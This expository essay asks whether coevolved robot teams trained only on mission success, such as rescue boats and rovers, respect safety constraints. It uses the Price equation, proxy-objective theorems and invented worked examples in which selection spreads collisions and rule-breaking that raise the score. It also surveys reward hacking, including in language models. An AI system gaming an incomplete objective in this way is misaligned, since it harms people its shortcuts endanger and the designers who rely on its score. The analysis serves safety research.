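# Can coevolved teams trained only on mission success be relied on to respect safety constraints?

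## How cooperative coevolution trains a team, and what relying on it would mean

Cooperative coevolution trains a team of robots or software agents in simulation. Each team member has its own population of candidate controllers. The algorithm forms teams from these candidates, runs each team through a mission, and breeds the next generation from the candidates that scored well. Engineers use it mostly for missions where success is easy to count at the end but hard to judge along the way.

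Sea rescue is such a mission. In *Multi-Objective Compliance-Integrated Coevolution*, Gonzalez, Paine and colleagues (2026) trained small unmanned boats to reach swimmers scattered over a 100-by-60-metre stretch of water. A boat rescues a swimmer by coming within a set distance, and the team's basic score is the number of swimmers rescued. The researchers also wanted the boats to avoid hitting one another, other traffic or anything else, to stay inside the operating area, and to respect the COLREGs, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, which include the right-of-way rules. The number of swimmers rescued doesn't measure any of this. Gonzalez and colleagues recognised this and added prescribed rules alongside the evolved behaviour for their river trials.

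Suppose someone offers a harbour a team of boats trained only on how many swimmers they reach, and the team reaches nearly all of them. Whether the harbour can rely on the boats to keep clear of other vessels depends on what each step of the training does and on what "rely" means.

### The training loop

An agent's policy is the rule that maps what it senses to what it does. Here the policy is a small neural network. On the rescue boats, the network takes in 16 numbers that summarise where swimmers and other vehicles are in eight sectors around the boat, and it outputs a speed and a heading. Training means finding good values for the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output for each input.

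*Shaping Fitness Functions for Coevolving Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Colby and Tumer, 2012) sets out the standard cooperative coevolution loop for a team of N agents.

1. The algorithm creates N populations, one per agent, each with k networks whose weights are random.
2. In every population it copies the k networks and mutates the copies, adding random amounts to their weights. Each population now holds 2k networks.
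3. It assembles 2k teams by drawing one network at random from each population.
4. It runs every team through a simulated mission.
5. It assigns each network a fitness, a number for how well it did.
6. It cuts each population back to k networks, with the fitter ones likelier to stay, and goes back to step 2.

This goes on for thousands of generations. The details vary between laboratories. Gonzalez and colleagues kept 50 networks per boat, and because swimmers appear in different places, they ran every team on 20 random layouts and averaged the results before selection. They ran 30,000 simulated missions to train each team that they took to the river.

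The fitness in step 5 is the only result of the mission that affects the weights. The boats' networks receive the positions of nearby vehicles, so they have the information they would need to keep clear. Whether they learn to do so depends on whether keeping clear changes the fitness values that the algorithm compares. The populations never mix, so a candidate for boat 3 competes only with other candidates for boat 3, although its fitness also depends on the teammates drawn for it.

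### Team fitness and difference fitness

The simplest option in step 5 is to give every member of a team the same score, the team fitness G. For the boats, G is the number of swimmers that at least one boat reached during the mission.

The trouble with G is credit. As Colby and Tumer point out, a good network that lands among poor teammates looks poor. A passenger on a good team looks good. With a hundred agents, the effect of any one of them is hard to make out among the effects of the other ninety-nine. The usual remedy is difference fitness, D, which compares the team's result with the result it would have had without the agent in question:

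D_i = G(team) − G(team without i)

Take three boats and three swimmers. Boats A and B both go to swimmer 1, boat C goes to swimmer 2, and no boat reaches swimmer 3, so G is 2.

| Boat | Swimmer reached | G without this boat | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Neither A nor B gets any credit, because either one alone would have rescued swimmer 1. If a mutated version of B heads for swimmer 3 instead, G rises to 3 and every boat has a D of 1, so selection will tend to keep that mutant.

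No agent can raise its own D at the team's expense. The term G(team without i) does not depend on anything agent i does, so if agent i changes its conduct and D_i goes up by one, G must have gone up by one too. *Co-Evolved Spiking Neural Network Ensembles via Marginal Contribution Fitness* (2026), which uses a close relative of D to evolve groups of networks, credits Wolpert and Tumer with showing that difference evaluations are aligned with the global objective.

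In practice the alignment is looser, because Gonzalez and colleagues delete boat i's positions from the recorded mission and count the swimmers again, rather than rerunning the mission without boat i. The other boats' recorded tracks still include their reactions to boat i. If boat i crowds a teammate away from a swimmer the teammate would have reached, that swimmer goes unrescued in both the full record and the edited one, so the missed rescue doesn't lower boat i's D. In a full rerun without boat i, the teammate would have rescued the swimmer, and boat i's D would have been lower.

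D contains no kind of information that G lacks, however the subtraction is done. If G has no term for collisions, neither half of the subtraction has one, and dividing credit better cannot add it. A team fitness with no term for a safety constraint is a silent fitness with respect to that constraint, and the D computed from it is silent too.

### The multi-rover task

Much of what researchers know about coevolved teams comes from the multi-rover task, a simulated benchmark that dates from 2004 and is still in use. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) uses it to test a new exploration method. In the task, rovers drive around a flat surface and try to observe points of interest, each with a value. The team gets its score at the end.

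In Colby and Tumer's version, only the closest observation of each point counts, so one rover per point is enough. Later versions add a coupling factor, the number of rovers that must be near a point at once for the observation to count. In *Multi-level Fitness Critics for Cooperative Coevolution*, Rockefeller, Khadka and Tumer (2020) placed 15 rovers among four points worth 10 in total, gave them 50 time steps, and varied the coupling factor from three to six.

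With coupling, a rover can do the right thing and get no credit from D until enough others happen to do the same. Suppose a point is worth 4 and has a coupling factor of three. If two rovers are there, the team scores nothing for the point and both have a D of zero. When a third arrives, each of the three has a D of 4, because losing any one of them would lose the point. If a fourth arrives, D drops back to zero for all four.

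The task also rewards rovers for gathering, which is when real vehicles would be most likely to collide. Rockefeller and colleagues write that they do not simulate collisions, "for simplicity". That is a fair choice in a study of coordination, but it means that even high scores don't show whether rovers using the same policies would collide on real ground.

### Sparse outcomes, and the contrast with reinforcement learning

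The swimmer count and the rover score are both sparse outcomes, so feedback arrives late and rarely, perhaps once per mission. *Novelty Seeking Multiagent Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer, 2023) describes the difficulty as flatness. Many different joint policies return the same fitness, often zero, so selection has no basis for choosing among them. D does not help, because it is non-zero only where G is non-zero.

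Coevolution can fail outright under these conditions. In *Curriculum Learning for Tightly Coupled Multiagent Systems*, Rockefeller, Mannion and Tumer (2019) trained 30 rovers on a task with a coupling factor of six. Over 50 trials, the teams' final score averaged zero, whether they were trained on D or G. They learned only when they started on easier versions of the task and worked up to the full one.

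The main reason to use evolution for sparse outcomes is that the alternative, multi-agent reinforcement learning, is harder to train on them. It also trains several agents by trial and error, but it adjusts their policies step by step towards higher reward, so it must estimate which of the hundreds of actions in a mission earned the reward. An evolutionary algorithm skips that estimate. According to Aydeniz and colleagues, its behaviour depends only on the final expected fitness of a policy. But in large policy spaces, evolution can be slow compared with methods that follow a gradient, the direction in which small changes to the weights raise the reward.

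Khadka, Majumdar and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Sample-Efficient Multiagent Coordination*, describe a small case with two rovers and two targets in which gradient-based learning and evolution each fail. The first rover is nearer to target 2 but has enough fuel to reach either target, while the second can reach only target 2. The team does best if the first rover takes the long trip to target 1. A standard gradient-based learner that received only the team reward learned nothing useful. When the researchers added a dense individual reward for being close to a target, it learned to navigate but sent the first rover to target 2. Evolution on the team score produced the same greedy solution, because random mutation was far more likely to find the short trip than the long one. The paper's own method, which runs both kinds of training side by side, is meant to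 avoid these failures.

The larger rover experiments gave similar results. At a coupling factor of three, all of Rockefeller and colleagues' coevolved teams learned the task, while MADDPG, a well-known reinforcement learning algorithm for teams, learned only at a coupling factor of one. Kagan Tumer of Oregon State University co-wrote all of these comparisons, and a group that specialised in reinforcement learning might have got better results from MADDPG.

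Reinforcement learning gives a reward at every step, so a designer can penalize the exact step at which two boats came too close. In coevolution, the team gets one score for the whole mission, so the designer has to combine that penalty with everything else that counts toward the score.

### Objectives and constraints

An objective is something a designer wants more of but would trade for something else at some rate. A safety constraint is a limit on behavior that must hold regardless of the mission score. By one test, a rule is an objective if some number of extra rescues would make up for breaking it.

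By that test, a single project can contain both kinds of rule. Gonzalez and colleagues want boats that follow right-of-way rules but can deliberately break them if necessary to reach a drowning swimmer. They treat right of way as an objective, so it gets a weight that an operator can adjust. But they write, "We cannot accept collisions in our hardware experiments", so they installed an override on the real boats that acts when two vehicles get too close. People who argue about whether a team is "safe" often disagree, without saying so, about which rules belong in which group.

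*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021), a review of methods for safe robot learning, defines the task and safety separately. The task is a cost J to minimise. Safety is a set of functions c that must stay at or below zero at every time step, even if violating that limit would reduce J. For the river boats, c could be 13 metres, the separation that the override was designed to protect, minus the distance to the nearest other vehicle.

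The review also describes a softer version, in which c may exceed zero by some amount and the designer adds a penalty for the excess to J. This is common and often useful, but it turns the constraint back into an objective. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a penalty of 100 for a collision, where an agent may still choose to collide if it expects more reward elsewhere. Raising the penalty increases the reward needed to outweigh a collision, but the agent can still trade one for the other.

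The standard coevolution loop compares networks by a single number, so anything a designer adds to the fitness in step 5 acts as an objective rather than a constraint. The closest thing to a constraint would be to discard every network that took part in a violation, meaning an event in which the team breaks a safety constraint. Even that would act only on violations that occurred in the simulated missions.

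### Three standards of reliance

People who say they can rely on a team to respect a constraint may have any of three very different kinds of evidence in mind. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) sorts the safety evidence on robot manipulation into empirical, statistical and formal, and the same categories apply to teams of vehicles.

The least demanding standard is a clean test record, in which the trained team is run through a number of missions and no violation is seen. This is evidence about those missions, but it does not by itself give the probability of a violation on the next one. Kim and colleagues note that such results do not guarantee that the team will generalise or that the tests covered rare cases. Testers also have trouble knowing how much they have covered. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) lists the lack of adequate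 coverage measures among the limits of testing and simulation.

A bounded violation rate is a stronger claim, but it holds only under stated conditions. For the boats, the claim might be that, with 95 per cent confidence, fewer than one mission in a thousand brings two vessels within four metres of each other, given randomly placed swimmers, no more than eight boats, and traffic that follows the COLREGs. This bound doesn't cover a helmsman who ignores right of way. It may not cover a replacement boat with a different policy either, because the evolved networks were selected for how well they performed with particular teammates. The NSF workshop report warns that assumptions about the distribution of inputs may fail in practice, and that probabilistic guarantees can miss rare events. At one violation per thousand missions, a service that runs twenty missions a day should expect a violation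 about every fifty days. That might be tolerable for survey rovers in an empty field, but it would not be for boats among swimmers.

The most demanding standard is a proof that violations cannot occur under stated assumptions. Such a proof might show that two boats never come closer than 13 metres, provided that they move as the model describes, their sensors report true positions, and their thrusters respond in time. Brunke and colleagues state that such guarantees derive only from the assumptions and structure of the formal problem. Gonzalez and colleagues had to deal with river currents that their model left out and that could push vehicles into each other. Kim and colleagues call this mismatch between model and world the abstraction gap and consider it inevitable.

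A measured rate is sometimes better evidence than a proof. A careful count of violations over a thousand missions in a harbour can be a better guide to safety there than a theorem about a crude model of the boat. A strict rule also doesn't guarantee strong evidence that the boats will follow it. A designer can write "never" into the specification when the only evidence is a series of tests without a violation.

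A high team fitness meets none of these standards if the fitness function doesn't measure safety. Colby and Tumer, like Rockefeller and colleagues, report how well their teams scored but don't count violations. Evidence on whether such a team would be safe among other traffic still has to be gathered.

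## What selection does to conduct that the score does not measure

Training on rescues alone can still change how often the boats collide. The same network weights produce both the rescues and the collisions, so an algorithm that keeps the networks with the most rescues also keeps whatever those networks do around other vessels. Whether collisions become more or less common depends on whether the candidates with the most rescues tend to collide more or less often than the others.

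### The Price equation

An exact formula gives the effect of selection on conduct that the score does not measure. Price (1970) derived it in *Selection and Covariance* for changes in the frequency of a gene from one generation to the next, and noted that it also holds outside genetics. His example was a course in which a student's chance of passing varies with IQ. The formula gives the difference in mean IQ between the students who start the course and those who finish it.

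For the boats, take one population of candidate networks. Let n be the number of copies a network leaves in the next generation. Let v be its violation rate, the average number of violations per mission in teams that include it, and let Δv be the difference between the violation rate of its copies and its own. Then:

change in mean v = Cov(n, v) / mean n + mean of (n × Δv) / mean n

The covariance, Cov(n, v), is positive if networks that violate more than average tend to leave more copies than average, and negative if they tend to leave fewer. The other term covers everything that makes copies differ from their parent. In an evolutionary algorithm that is mostly mutation, though in a coevolved team a network's violation rate can also change because its teammates have changed.

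Biologists use "fitness" for n itself, but in an evolutionary algorithm it is a score F that determines n. Under fitness-proportional selection, a network's expected number of copies is proportional to its score, so the covariance term becomes Cov(F, v) / mean F. The average violation rate changes by that amount plus a term for mutation. Other selection rules, such as keeping only the best half, change the rate by different amounts.

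Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, stresses that the equation is an identity. It follows from definitions and predicts nothing until someone supplies the covariance between trait and fitness. Critics have compared it to a footballer explaining that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly that. The equation is similarly useful to someone deciding whether to trust a fitness score that omits safety, because it identifies the covariance as the quantity to measure.

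Gardner also writes the covariance as the slope of the best-fitting straight line of fitness against the trait, multiplied by the trait's variance. Selection therefore cannot change a trait that does not vary. If every network in the population cuts across traffic, selecting among them cannot reduce this behavior until a mutation produces a network that keeps clear.

The computer scientists Bassett, Potter and De Jong (2004), in *Looking Under the EA Hood with Price's Equation*, used the equation to study an algorithm as it searched for the maximum of a standard test function with 30 variables. They gave crossover (the mixing of two parents) and mutation a term each and tracked all the terms during the search. They made 100 runs with each of two kinds of mutation. When the mutations had a fixed, small size, the spread of the effects showed that crossover was producing the occasional exceptional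 individuals that selection then kept. This was not visible in the averages, where the effects of crossover and mutation were close to zero and selection appeared to account for all the improvement.

Bassett and colleagues tracked fitness, but the equation applies to any measurable attribute. A designer who logs collisions in each simulated mission could compute their covariance with fitness in every generation without changing the fitness function.

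### Four cases under a silent fitness

A silent fitness function has no term for safety violations (v), but fitness (F) can still be correlated with them. There are four cases, depending on how a violation affects the mission and whether the simulator represents its effects.

Violations may hurt the mission. Suppose a simulated boat stops dead after a collision and rescues nobody for the rest of the mission. Networks whose boats collide often then tend to score lower. The covariance between collision rate and score is negative, so collisions become rarer even though the score doesn't penalize them directly. This is incidental compliance, meaning respect for a constraint that arises only because it also helps the mission score. It is the best argument for trusting a team trained on mission success alone.

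Violations may not affect the score. For example, passing another boat on the wrong side can take exactly as long as passing it on the correct side. The covariance is then zero on average, and the violation rate drifts depending on which networks happen to survive. If half the networks pass on the wrong side and are otherwise no different from the rest, then without mutation the habit has an even chance of eventually spreading to the whole population.

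Random mutations to the weights of a network that performs a precise avoiding manoeuvre will more often spoil the manoeuvre than improve it. When Bassett and colleagues let the size of mutations adapt during the run, the mutations lowered fitness on average, and selection made up the loss by discarding the damaged individuals. Selection cannot do this for a trait that has no effect on fitness. A team could therefore start with safe conduct on the water, perhaps because a designer seeded it with a hand-written policy, and lose it over a few thousand generations without any gain in rescues.

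Strict neutrality is also less common than it looks. Hersch and Phillips (2004), writing about natural selection, point out that a trait's covariance with fitness includes indirect selection, meaning selection on correlated traits. Fast boats may reach more swimmers, but they may also break right-of-way rules more often because they have less time to respond. Selection for speed then spreads the violations too, even if breaking the rules never saves time.

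Violations may help the mission. Cutting in front of a ferry avoids a detour and leaves time to reach another swimmer. Violations then covary positively with the mission score, so selection spreads them. A better search algorithm doesn't help in this case, because it finds the shortcut sooner.

Finally, a violation may have no consequence in the simulator. Boats that would wreck each other on a real river may pass through each other in simulation, as rovers do in benchmarks that don't model collisions. The simulated covariance then reflects only the route. A straight path through a teammate is shorter than a curve around it, so the simulator rewards a collision that would have ended a real mission. Training in such a simulator would not produce the incidental compliance that a designer might reasonably expect, given that wrecked boats can't rescue anyone.

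Price suggested imagining a scatter plot of offspring against the trait and asking whether a line fitted to it would have a nonzero slope. This check works for all four cases, and for a coevolved team, the simulator can produce the points for an actual plot.

### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. One population holds candidates for a single boat, and every candidate has the same teammates. Half the candidates cut across traffic, and their teams average 18 rescues and 0.4 collisions per mission. The other half keep clear of it, and their teams average 16 rescues and 0.05 collisions. Fitness is the number of rescues, and there is no mutation.

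Mean fitness is 17 and the mean collision rate is 0.225. Candidates that cut across are 1 rescue and 0.175 collisions above the means, and candidates that keep clear are below them by the same amounts, so the covariance between fitness and collision rate is 1 × 0.175 = 0.175. Fitness-proportional selection therefore raises the mean collision rate by 0.175 / 17, or about 0.010, from 0.225 to 0.235.

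The ratio of cutters to keepers grows by a factor of 18/16 each generation. The effect of one generation is small, but after 19 generations about 90 per cent of the population cuts across traffic, and after 40 generations 99 per cent does. The boats train for thousands of generations. If the algorithm instead keeps only the top half, every survivor is a cutter after one generation, and the mean collision rate rises from 0.225 to 0.4.

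The population mean also understates the collisions the harbour would see. *Applying Price's Equation to Survival Selection* notes that people who use evolutionary algorithms usually care about the best individuals, not the average. Here the individual with the most rescues is a cutter from the start, so a designer who picks it for the real boat gets 0.4 collisions per mission even if the population has barely changed.

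Teams that keep clear can score higher if each collision takes enough rescues off the score. If it takes off c rescues, cutters average 18 − 0.4c and keepers average 16 − 0.05c. Keepers then score higher only when 0.35c is greater than 2, so c has to exceed about 5.7. The arithmetic is the same whether the loss comes from a simulated wreck or a designer's penalty, though choosing the size of a penalty raises other problems.

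### How far incidental compliance reaches

Selection favours keeping clear only if a collision loses the team more than about 5.7 rescues on average. Suppose that a collision in the simulator disables the boat and loses the team three rescues on average. Cutters then score 16.8 and keepers 15.85, so cutting still spreads. If a collision loses the team eight rescues, cutters score 14.8 and keepers 15.6, so the population moves towards keeping clear. Selection on mission success therefore produces compliance only when the expected loss from violations exceeds the gain from the conduct that causes them.

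That loss shrinks as the mission goes on. A boat that wrecks itself in the first minute loses all the rescues it would have made later, but one that does so while reaching the last swimmer loses nothing that the rescue count includes. The loss is also smaller in a large team, where G hardly falls because teammates can pick up the swimmers that a disabled boat would have reached. So selection on G can produce boats that are careful early and reckless near the end, or careful in small teams and reckless in large ones.

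A team trained only on rescues is more likely to learn some constraints than others. All the swimmers are inside the operating area, so a boat that leaves it usually wastes time, and the team will probably learn to stay in. Collisions reduce the number of rescues if the simulator represents the damage. But passing another vessel at five metres, when the minimum separation is 13, does no damage and saves part of a detour. Most breaches of right of way also leave both vessels unharmed, and the vessel that failed to give way arrives sooner. A designer could see a trained team avoid every collision and wrongly conclude that it had learned the rules that exist to prevent them.

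Incidental compliance can also disappear when conditions change after training. For example, rescue boats might learn to avoid driftwood because it damages their simulated propellers, and later get sturdier propellers. If the networks then evolve further in a simulator with the new propellers, selection no longer maintains the habit. The boats may avoid running over swimmers for an equally fragile reason, if a boat that hits a swimmer doesn't score the rescue.

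### Why difference fitness does not help

A short proof shows why difference fitness, D, is silent whenever G is. Let r(x) be the part of the record of mission x that G uses, which for the boats is a list of who reached which swimmer. To call G silent about collisions means that G can be computed from r(x) alone, so G(x) = g(r(x)) for some function g. Then:

D_i(x) = g(r(x)) − g(r(x without i))

Suppose missions x and y have the same rescues, both when boat i is included and when it is left out, and differ only in that boat i scrapes a moored yacht in y. Both terms of D_i are the same for x and y, so D_i is the same, and selection on D cannot favor the boat that avoided the yacht.

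The proof covers anything an algorithm computes from values of G. For instance, *Balancing Selection Pressures, Multiple Objectives, and Neural Modularity* (2017) describes coevolution in which each candidate plays in several random teams, so that a bad agent is less likely to benefit from one lucky draw of good teammates. Averaging the scores from those teams gives a more accurate estimate of the candidate's contribution to the score, but the average still doesn't measure any conduct that G leaves out.

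D can speed up the spread of violations. Suppose that in the invented example the teammates alone would rescue 12 swimmers. A cutter then has a D of 6 and a keeper has a D of 4. The gap is still two rescues, but it is larger relative to the mean, which is now 5. Under fitness-proportional selection, the mean collision rate therefore rises to 0.26 in one generation, instead of 0.235 under G. If the algorithm keeps the top half, D and G give the same result because they rank the candidates in the same order. In real training the teammates vary, and D removes much of the noise they add, so selection more reliably favors whatever raises the score, including the shortcut.

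The practical version of D, which deletes a boat from the recorded mission instead of rerunning the mission without it, can also weaken incidental compliance. Suppose boat A rams boat B and disables it. The rescues B would have made later are missing from both the full record and the record without A, so they cancel in the subtraction and do not lower A's D. A loses fitness only for the swimmers it fails to reach itself. Under plain G, the loss of B's rescues would also lower the fitness of A's candidates.

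### The theorem on omitted attributes

The Price equation covers one generation at a time. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines where long optimisation leads when the objective leaves out something its designer cares about. In its model, the state of the world has L attributes, and the designer wants more of each. The agent optimises a proxy objective that depends on only some of them. For the boats, the attributes might be rescues, clearance from other vessels and respect for right of way, and the proxy might be G, which contains only rescues.

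The model rests on four assumptions:

1. The attributes compete for a shared resource. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and increases strictly with every attribute. Giving up some of one attribute therefore always leaves room for more of another.
2. Each attribute has a lower bound.
3. The designer's utility and the proxy are continuous, and each increases strictly with every attribute it includes.
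4. Optimisation is complete, meaning that the proxy approaches the highest value that any possible state allows, or grows without limit if there is no highest value.

If the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lower bound. If clearance were still above its minimum, the process could reduce it slightly and use the freed resource for slightly more rescues. This would raise the proxy score, so the process could not have settled at the best state for the proxy.

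An omitted attribute at its minimum might still be tolerable, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a further theorem about how much the designer loses. It assumes that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough for its loss to outweigh the gains elsewhere. Then, for any level of utility the designer names, optimisation ends below that level if the lower bound on that attribute is low enough. This holds for every proxy that omits an attribute and for every optimisation method that meets the assumptions.

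Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, leaving out diversity and community well-being, which is the hardest of the four to measure. True utility rises at first, levels off and then drops. The same eventually happens with all six possible pairs of attributes.

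### Whether the assumptions hold for a rescue team

For boats, the resource that clearance and rescues share is mostly time. Seconds spent on a detour around a ferry can't be spent reaching swimmers, so the two compete over much of their range. The assumption that they compete fails where violations hurt the mission. If contact wrecks a boat, giving up the last metre of clearance frees no time for rescues, so the trade the proof relies on isn't possible. This is why incidental compliance is the main exception to the theorem.

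The exception changes where training settles, but it doesn't necessarily make the team meet the safety limit. Suppose rescues increase as boats pass closer to one another, down to four metres, and then decrease because the current pushes some boats into contact. Training on rescues would tend to settle near four metres, which is much better than the zero metres the theorem would give but far short of a required separation of 13 metres. Training on a score that leaves out clearance leads towards the clearance that produces the most rescues, which would match the harbour's requirement only by luck.

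A larger safety margin is also not always better. Once boats stay 13 metres apart, 50 metres may be no improvement. This departs from the third assumption, and it means that the first part of the loss is harmless. A team that passed at 50 metres can close to 20 and make more rescues without harming anyone. But G does not include the 13-metre limit, so the same selection pressure continues past it.

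The lower bound determines how much the harbour can lose. The number of boats limits collisions per mission, so the theorem's unlimited losses would require a setting with fewer physical limits. But with people in the water, even limited losses can be serious enough for the harbour to refuse the boats.

Complete optimisation is the least realistic of the four assumptions. A small network with 16 inputs cannot represent every possible policy, and coevolution often stalls well short of the best one. Teams that never learn a task have not given up any safety to perform it. The recommender example also suggests that a modest amount of optimisation can leave the designer better off than none. But to know when to stop, before the decline begins, the designer has to measure the violations that the fitness leaves out. The Price equation does not assume complete optimisation. If the covariance between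 fitness and violations is positive, violations increase in that generation unless mutation offsets the rise, however far the team is from its best score.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two changes to the setup can help. If the agent must hold every omitted attribute constant, then any gain in the proxy is a real gain. They admit that this is hard to arrange for a large and partly unknown set of attributes. Alternatively, the designer can observe the results and revise the proxy at regular intervals. This guarantees improvement if the proxy always contains the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource, if the world doesn't change too fast between revisions, and if the agent is "efficient", meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only when doing so raises the proxy.

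Revising the fitness function suits coevolution quite well, because training happens in simulation and a designer can pause it every hundred generations, count collisions and change the function. However, evolution does not meet the efficiency condition, because drift and mutation can make a team lose a safe habit without gaining any rescues. The guarantee therefore does not apply, though regular inspection is still worthwhile.

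### Later work on proxy objectives

Most recent work on proxies concerns language models, where the proxy is usually a learned estimate of what people prefer. Much of the mathematics also applies to boats. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, follows Skalse and colleagues in using "reward hacking" for cases where optimising an imperfect proxy strictly lowers expected performance on the true objective. This test is useful because optimising an incomplete proxy can still do more good than harm.

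For the invented boats, whether training is an improvement depends on how many lost rescues the harbour considers as bad as one collision. If the answer is ten, cutters are worth 18 − 4 = 14 and keepers are worth 16 − 0.5 = 15.5. Keeping the top half by rescue count then raises mean rescues from 17 to 18 but lowers the mean true value from 14.75 to 14. If the answer is three, cutters are worth 16.8 and keepers 15.85, so the same training is an improvement. The dividing line is again about 5.7 rescues per collision. Two people who agree on the measured results can therefore disagree about whether the training went wrong, because they weigh collisions differently.

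*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats the proxy reward as a weighted sum of real acceptability and a spurious feature. Training multiplies each output's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, much as selection changes each policy's share of the population. The outputs that gain most may have earned their reward through either part. In one example with two possible outputs, training lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward had seemed to predict acceptance. The swimmer count has a similar structure, since it equals the true value plus the collision harm that the count leaves out. Stronger selection amplifies both parts, as the jump to 0.4 under the harsher rule illustrates.

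How bad this gets at the extremes depends on why the top scorers score well. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a result about the gap between a proxy and the true goal. As extreme values of the gap become more common relative to extreme values of the goal, selecting for ever higher proxy scores becomes first useless and then harmful. Picking the top-scoring boat is a reasonable way to get a good one if the best scores come mostly from better search patterns, but a way to get a dangerous one if they come mostly from extra risk. Evaluators cannot tell from the score alone which is the case.

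Adding terms to the objective can also lead an agent to pursue an intermediate goal instead of the final one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, in a small model, that even a slight reward for an intermediate goal can cause severe misalignment. In that model, reaching the final goal earns a large reward but then keeps the agent in an ordinary state for a very long time, so a policy that maximises average reward stays at the intermediate goal forever. Designers of missions with sparse rewards often reward intermediate steps, such as getting close to a swimmer, which may give a boat a reason to loiter. The effect should be weaker in a rescue mission than in the model, because the mission ends after a fixed time.

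*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the most pessimistic of these results. The paper calls an objective consequentialist if it scores only outcomes, not the actions that led to them, as G does for the boats. It gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent with virtually any fixed objective of this kind produces a catastrophe, defined as performance well below what an agent with no knowledge of the world or of the designer's wishes would achieve. A safe objective would have to contain an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and limiting the agent's capability by the right amount gives valuable results.

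The theorem concerns an agent that knows its environment and finds the best policy in it, and a small evolved network falls far short of that. The paper's example of harmless incompetence, an untrained humanoid robot that falls over and lies still, doesn't fit the harbour either, because an untrained boat with its motor running can hit a swimmer. The point that harm can increase with skill still applies, since rovers crowd one another at a point of interest only once they have learned to gather there.

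## How team members adapt to one another, and what happens when partners change

The invented example held the teammates fixed, so cutting across traffic gained the same two rescues in every generation. In real coevolution the teammates also evolve, and a manoeuvre that gains two rescues now may lose three a hundred generations later. *Cooperative Coevolution and Univariate Estimation of Distribution Algorithms*, an extended abstract on the theory of these methods, calls it the hallmark of coevolution that the ranking of two candidates can reverse when the other individuals in the system change. A boat that has learned to keep clear of its current teammates therefore may or may not keep clear of others, depending on why the habit raised its score.

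### Relative overgeneralisation

Suppose 16 people are clinging to a raft that two boats can tow to safety but one cannot. Other swimmers are in open water, where a single boat has time to reach six of them. Each boat's population contains two kinds of network, one that goes to the raft and one that searches the open water. The pairings produce these invented numbers of rescues:

| | Boat B goes to the raft | Boat B searches |
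|---|---|---|
| Boat A goes to the raft | 16 | 6 |
| Boat A searches | 6 | 12 |

The best team sends both boats to the raft and makes 16 rescues. But suppose only a third of the networks in each population go there at first. With random partners, a network that goes to the raft gets help a third of the time and averages 9.3 rescues, while one that searches averages 10. Selection in both populations then favours searching, so networks that go to the raft get help even less often, and the team settles at 12 rescues. Going to the raft averages more rescues than searching only when more than three-eighths of potential partners go too.

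Wiegand (2003), in *An Analysis of Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms*, studied such dynamics using a model from evolutionary game theory with two infinitely large populations. A network's fitness is its average reward over every member of the other population, and its share of its own population grows in proportion to that fitness. Wiegand found that the populations could gather on a low, broad peak of the joint score and miss a taller, narrower one. He called this relative overgeneralisation, in which an action that does fairly well with many partners beats one that is best with the right partner. He concluded that cooperative coevolution is not generally suited to finding the single best solution to a fixed problem.

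Panait, Wiegand and Luke (2004), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of a Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithm Biased for Optimization*, tested a correction on a problem with two such peaks. The taller peak was three times as high as the other, but its width setting was about fifty times smaller. The correction made a candidate's fitness a weighted sum of the reward it received and the reward it would have received with its ideal partner. They could compute the ideal partner exactly in their test problem, but a designer of rescue boats could not. Even with the exact ideal partner, the weight that worked depended heavily on the shape of the problem, and they proposed a randomised version that was less sensitive to it.

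### Reaching the best team score

A simpler correction is to pair each network with several random partners and keep only its best result. In the raft example, a raft-goer with five partners meets at least one other raft-goer 87 per cent of the time. Its best result averages 14.7 rescues, compared with 12.0 for a searcher, so selection now favours the raft. Two partners are barely enough, with averages of 11.6 rescues for a raft-goer and 11.3 for a searcher.

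*Cooperative Coevolution and Univariate Estimation of Distribution Algorithms* recounts a more general proof of this by Panait, Tuyls and Luke. For any chance of failure that a designer will tolerate, the populations will reach the best joint solution if enough partners are used. The proof assumes infinite populations and no mutation. Panait's *Theoretical Convergence Guarantees for Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms* (2010) used an extended model to show that the algorithms reach the global optimum "if properly set and if given enough resources". The resources matter in practice, because testing every network with five partners instead of one takes about five times as many simulated missions.

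The optimum in these results is the optimum of G, so when the fitness doesn't include separation between boats, the guarantee doesn't cover it. Suppose two boats towing the raft pass within four metres of each other, while two searchers stay far apart. The searchers, stuck at 12 rescues, then respect the 13-metre limit, and the improved algorithm finds the towing team that breaks it. On another stretch of water, the searchers' paths might cross instead, and the improved algorithm would make the team safer. A better algorithm also brings training closer to the complete optimisation that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem assumes.

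### Robustness to changes in teammates

The same tendency can look like a strength. In *Robustness in Cooperative Coevolution*, Wiegand and Potter (2006) report that coevolutionary algorithms train teams quite well, despite doubts about them as optimisers. They attribute this to coevolution finding behaviour that is good, though perhaps not the best, and that still works when other team members change. They support this explanation with a theoretical model and a simple experiment, and describe the results as first steps.

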